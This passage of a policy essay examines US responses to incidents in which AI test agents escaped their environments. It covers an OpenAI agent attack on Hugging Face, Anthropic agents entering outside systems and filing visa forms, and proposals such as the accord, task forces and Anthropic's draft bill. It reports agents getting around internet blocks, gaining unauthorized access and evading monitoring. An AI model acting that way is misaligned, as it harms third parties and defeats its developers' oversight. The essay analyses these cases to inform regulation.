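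OpenAI has software that monitors agents' written reasoning, but was not using it during these tests. The company says the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, though OpenAI has improved its monitoring with what it learned from the incident. Staff also received an alert in June and let the test continue, so better monitoring would help only if someone acted on the alerts.

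Agents from other companies have also reached outside systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports four cases in which Anthropic's models entered third-party systems without authorisation, and mentions an incident at Meta. Anthropic's test agents also filled in a public form on the US State Department's website. According to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, one model submitted a visa application in May and 19 more in August. The department processed none of them, and its systems were not compromised.

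### What the incidents prove about control

To some degree, OpenAI's agents met all three of Bengio and colleagues' conditions for a loss of control: ability, a tendency to act against people's intentions, and access, much of which the agents obtained themselves. But OpenAI was able to stop its tests, so the incident is better described as a temporary failure of control.

OpenAI had told the agents to hack, so their behaviour is weaker evidence of how agents would act in ordinary work. But there were signs of the same behaviour outside hacking tests. On 8 May, an agent in training was supposed to complete a spreadsheet using files it could not reach. It tried to get around the block on internet access and failed. The visa forms are also hard to explain as the result of a hacking task.

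The findings apply more to internal tests than to products. OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise its surroundings during ExploitGym and found that ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could make such attempts more than 100 times rarer. No one outside OpenAI has confirmed that figure. If it is right, the greatest danger may arise before release, when China's filing system does not apply and American officials depend on what companies tell them.

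The incidents do not settle how likely a catastrophe is. The agents were pursuing a test score, which does not establish that a future system would try to hurt people or resist a shutdown. But a system with no hostile aim could still cause great damage if it broke into a hospital or power company to complete its task. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Planned Obsolescence) that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last one.

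Regulators now know from experience that AI agents sometimes escape test environments. They still have no data to calculate how often an escape would lead to mass deaths, so a break-even analysis would depend on expert judgement for that step. The incidents make it much easier to justify inexpensive measures, such as secure test environments and quick reporting of incidents, because these also prevent break-ins like those that have already happened.

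### Pauses and promises

OpenAI responded first. It isolated the research model's weights, paused some training of its latest models intended for release and moved staff to security and safety work. When it published its report on 26 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) recounts that in September another internal model gained limited internet access through a network mistake, and OpenAI again paused some training. The company lost time and money through these pauses, but no law required them, and OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to resume.

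Meanwhile, the White House was discussing a framework for reviewing frontier models before release. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reported on 4 August that officials had no plan to publish it. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack had not yet been released, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that the framework had no process for companies to tell the public about incidents involving such models.

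On 29 September President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* gives the document's title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", so the two names refer to the same agreement. Each company promises four layers of control:

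1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour and prevent it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator also checks them.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the results and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord creates no new legal requirements. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding". The FTC could still act against a company that misled consumers about keeping its promises. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

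### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days later Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson and two other officials. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) reports that the group will review how companies notify agencies about hacks and other failures, and recommend what role the government should play. It has 120 days to report, until the beginning of February 2027.

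In October the group told AI companies to report security incidents and fix them. It called this a national security duty rather than a voluntary step, but UA.News notes that the published account gave no penalty or means of checking compliance. Clayton said on 17 October that the group was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), which suggests that the October demand was not legally binding.

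A company would still take a risk by ignoring the demand. The FTC was already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and the Commerce Department had shown in June that it could take a model offline within hours. This pressure may produce reports, but companies still need to know which incidents count, how soon they must report them and what protection they will get for being candid.

The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes the task force's job as coordinating investigations and prosecutions involving AI and working with Clayton's group. The task force can help enforce existing laws but cannot create a duty to test models. So by early December, the federal government had not made either the accord's audits or the demand for incident reports a clear legal obligation.

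### The main proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed several measures to address dangerous AI. The House's FRONTIER Act, from Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte, would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* also describes a Senate draft on catastrophic risks by John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. Representative Ted Lieu backs a bill that would make companies report incidents and set up a formal system of responses, from an initial slowdown to a complete shutdown. Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026), a Hungarian report, says that Lieu found it embarrassing that officials had needed an export law to stop Anthropic's models.

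| Proposal | Who would set or check the standards | Who could stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | A federal agency with strong powers to write rules, and auditors | The government |
| Industry body modelled on FINRA | The industry, ideally under government supervision | Depends on the law behind it |
| New federal agency | The agency's own experts | The agency, if Congress gave it that power |
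| Anthropic's draft bill | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | A federal judge, at the department's request |

Even some sceptics of regulation favour required tests and audits. Lorica generally prefers to apply existing laws to particular uses of AI, but would support giving independent evaluators access to internal models and making companies report serious incidents. His main worry is who pays the evaluators. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and those agencies gave top grades to many bad mortgage investments. He prefers the example of Underwriters Laboratories, a product-testing organisation with independent standards.

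Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American securities brokers. It could use the industry's expertise and might revise technical standards faster than Congress could. Sam Altman and Elon Musk praised the idea, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told Trump that a national AI regulator would be a mistake.

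Ramzanali and Lenhart point out that FINRA enforces federal securities laws and is supervised by a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Even with this supervision, the campaign group Better Markets doubts that FINRA polices brokers adequately. An AI version of FINRA would begin without equivalent laws or a supervising agency. If Congress created only the industry body, AI companies could end up writing and enforcing their own rules.

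Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create a new expert agency instead. They compare the current mix of export controls, consumer law and state rules to software that programmers keep patching until it becomes almost impossible to improve. Their agency would require safety tests and transparency, promote competition and protect data. It could therefore address both capability risk and data risk, which existing authorities usually handle separately.

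A new agency would take time to build and would have to compete with AI companies for skilled staff. A broad mandate could also delay the law creating it, because members of Congress would have to agree on privacy and competition as well as AI safety. Congress could begin with incident reports and tests, assign them to an existing department and transfer them to the new agency later. Ramzanali and Lenhart would probably call this another patch, but the reports and tests would provide evidence while Congress debates the larger reform.

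### Testing Anthropic's draft against the incidents

Politico reported in October that Anthropic had privately shared a draft bill with lawmakers. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the bill would require large developers to test their models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators would have 72 hours to tell the department about an imminent danger. Companies could pay these evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*.

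Under the draft bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, the same thresholds as in California's SB 53. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to block the model, and other agencies would be barred from suspending one.

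The Hugging Face attack would probably count as the kind of danger the trigger covers, since agents that had evaded OpenAI's controls carried out a cyberattack. The department would find it much harder to show that the danger was large and imminent enough. Baker Botts notes that no recently disclosed incident had caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. The trigger concerns future harm, so the department could have argued that the agents might do far more damage next time. But nobody outside OpenAI could have linked its model to the attack before 20 July, and by then the company had begun stopping the tests.

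The visa applications would not come close to the threshold, because nobody was hurt, the department did not process the forms, and using a public form is hardly a cyberattack. On the facts now known, the government could not have blocked either company's model under the draft.

That result is reasonable for the visa forms, which need an explanation and a repair. It is less satisfactory in OpenAI's case, because the company resumed its tests in July before it understood how agents had escaped earlier restrictions. A regulator that knew this could reasonably have ordered OpenAI to keep the tests offline until an outsider had checked the repairs. Lieu's system of graded responses would suit such a case better than a power reserved for catastrophes.

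The trigger also specifies the size of the harm but not how likely it must be. Suppose evaluators believe a model has a 2% chance of enabling a cyberattack next month that would cause $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $2 billion, but a judge could decide that an attack this unlikely isn't imminent. Congress could reduce this uncertainty by telling judges to consider both the probability and the scale of harm.

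### Objections and Anthropic's reply

Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the draft would let a model stay on the market even if it might kill a few people, and that fraud would never justify blocking one. Leaving fraud out of a law on catastrophes is defensible, because the FTC can already act against it. But the draft's ban on action by other agencies could prevent the FTC from getting a model suspended, which would weaken existing protection.

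Critics also object that the draft would override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, the newsletter writer thezvi accuses Anthropic of trying to use the last months of a Republican Congress to override important state laws in exchange for some transparency but little enforcement. He also quotes Ketan Ramakrishnan, who calls the bill "astonishingly bad".

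Charlie Bullock, also quoted there, considers it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act on rule-making and emergency shutdowns. He thinks its provisions on auditors are better in some respects, and he sees a reason to limit shutdown powers if a president might use them against a company he dislikes. Anthropic has an obvious interest in such limits after the June suspension, but the argument for judicial review is still sound because the government never published the evidence behind that order. Judicial review does not require such a high threshold, though, since a judge could also review an order based on a lower one.

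Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the company had tried to put its published ideas into legal language and that parts of the draft could be improved. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi quotes him as saying that Congress should override state safety laws only in return for a very strong federal standard. Cimino promised to make clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. thezvi answers that the draft lacked the strong federal standard that was supposed to justify overriding the states.

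Cimino also said the aim was to let the Commerce Department ask a court to block a model with "dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards". This sounds considerably broader than the leaked text. Under that standard, the department would have had a much stronger case for restricting OpenAI's research model, which had shown dangerous hacking skills while its safeguards failed. If Anthropic intends this broader standard, it should substitute it for the requirement of an imminent catastrophe when it rewrites the bill.

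### Voluntary commitments or binding law

Supporters of the accord can point to its speed and flexibility. The companies signed it ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack, long before Congress could have passed a detailed law, and they can revise their controls as models change. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes it as a step towards self-regulation, though he thinks important questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered.

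Much of the evidence about Hugging Face also came from voluntary cooperation. The newsletter Platformer notes that OpenAI did not have to publish so much detail and chose to let in outside investigators. Clayton also wants candid discussions that keep the government informed without holding back development.

The investigation also shows the weakness of this arrangement. OpenAI set the investigation's scope and could remove non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, but acknowledge that they worried developers might not invite outsiders again, and that this influenced their judgements. They spent six days at OpenAI and used AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts. Investigators with a legal right of access would depend less on the company's goodwill, but would still need enough time and staff.

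A voluntary system also does little about a company that refuses to join or later withdraws. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Mother Jones that companies need stronger incentives to test for problems and fix them. OpenAI already had reasons to prevent the attack, including its reputation, but Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several warnings.

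The evidence for binding rules on incident reporting and test security is stronger than the evidence for a general licence for every frontier model. Several companies have already failed to contain their agents, and Congress could pass these rules without agreeing on how likely extinction is. Unlike California's law, a federal law should cover unauthorised access even when nobody is hurt. It should also treat companies that report incidents promptly more leniently than those that conceal them.

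### Prospects in the next Congress

Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. They have largely resisted overriding state AI laws, while many technology companies want a single national standard. Bills that have not passed by then will expire, so supporters of the FRONTIER Act would have to reintroduce it. Trump could veto a new bill, and Congress would need two-thirds majorities in both chambers to override him.

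Ambitious measures, such as a new agency or a pause in frontier development, are therefore unlikely. Lorica expects many proposals to struggle but thinks some could become tests for candidates in the 2028 Democratic presidential primary. A narrow law on incident reporting is more likely. Anthropic's draft includes incident reporting, Clayton's group is considering it, and three states have already passed versions of it. The president should also have the group's recommendations by early February, but he and the Democrats would still have to agree on whether the federal law replaces the states' rules.
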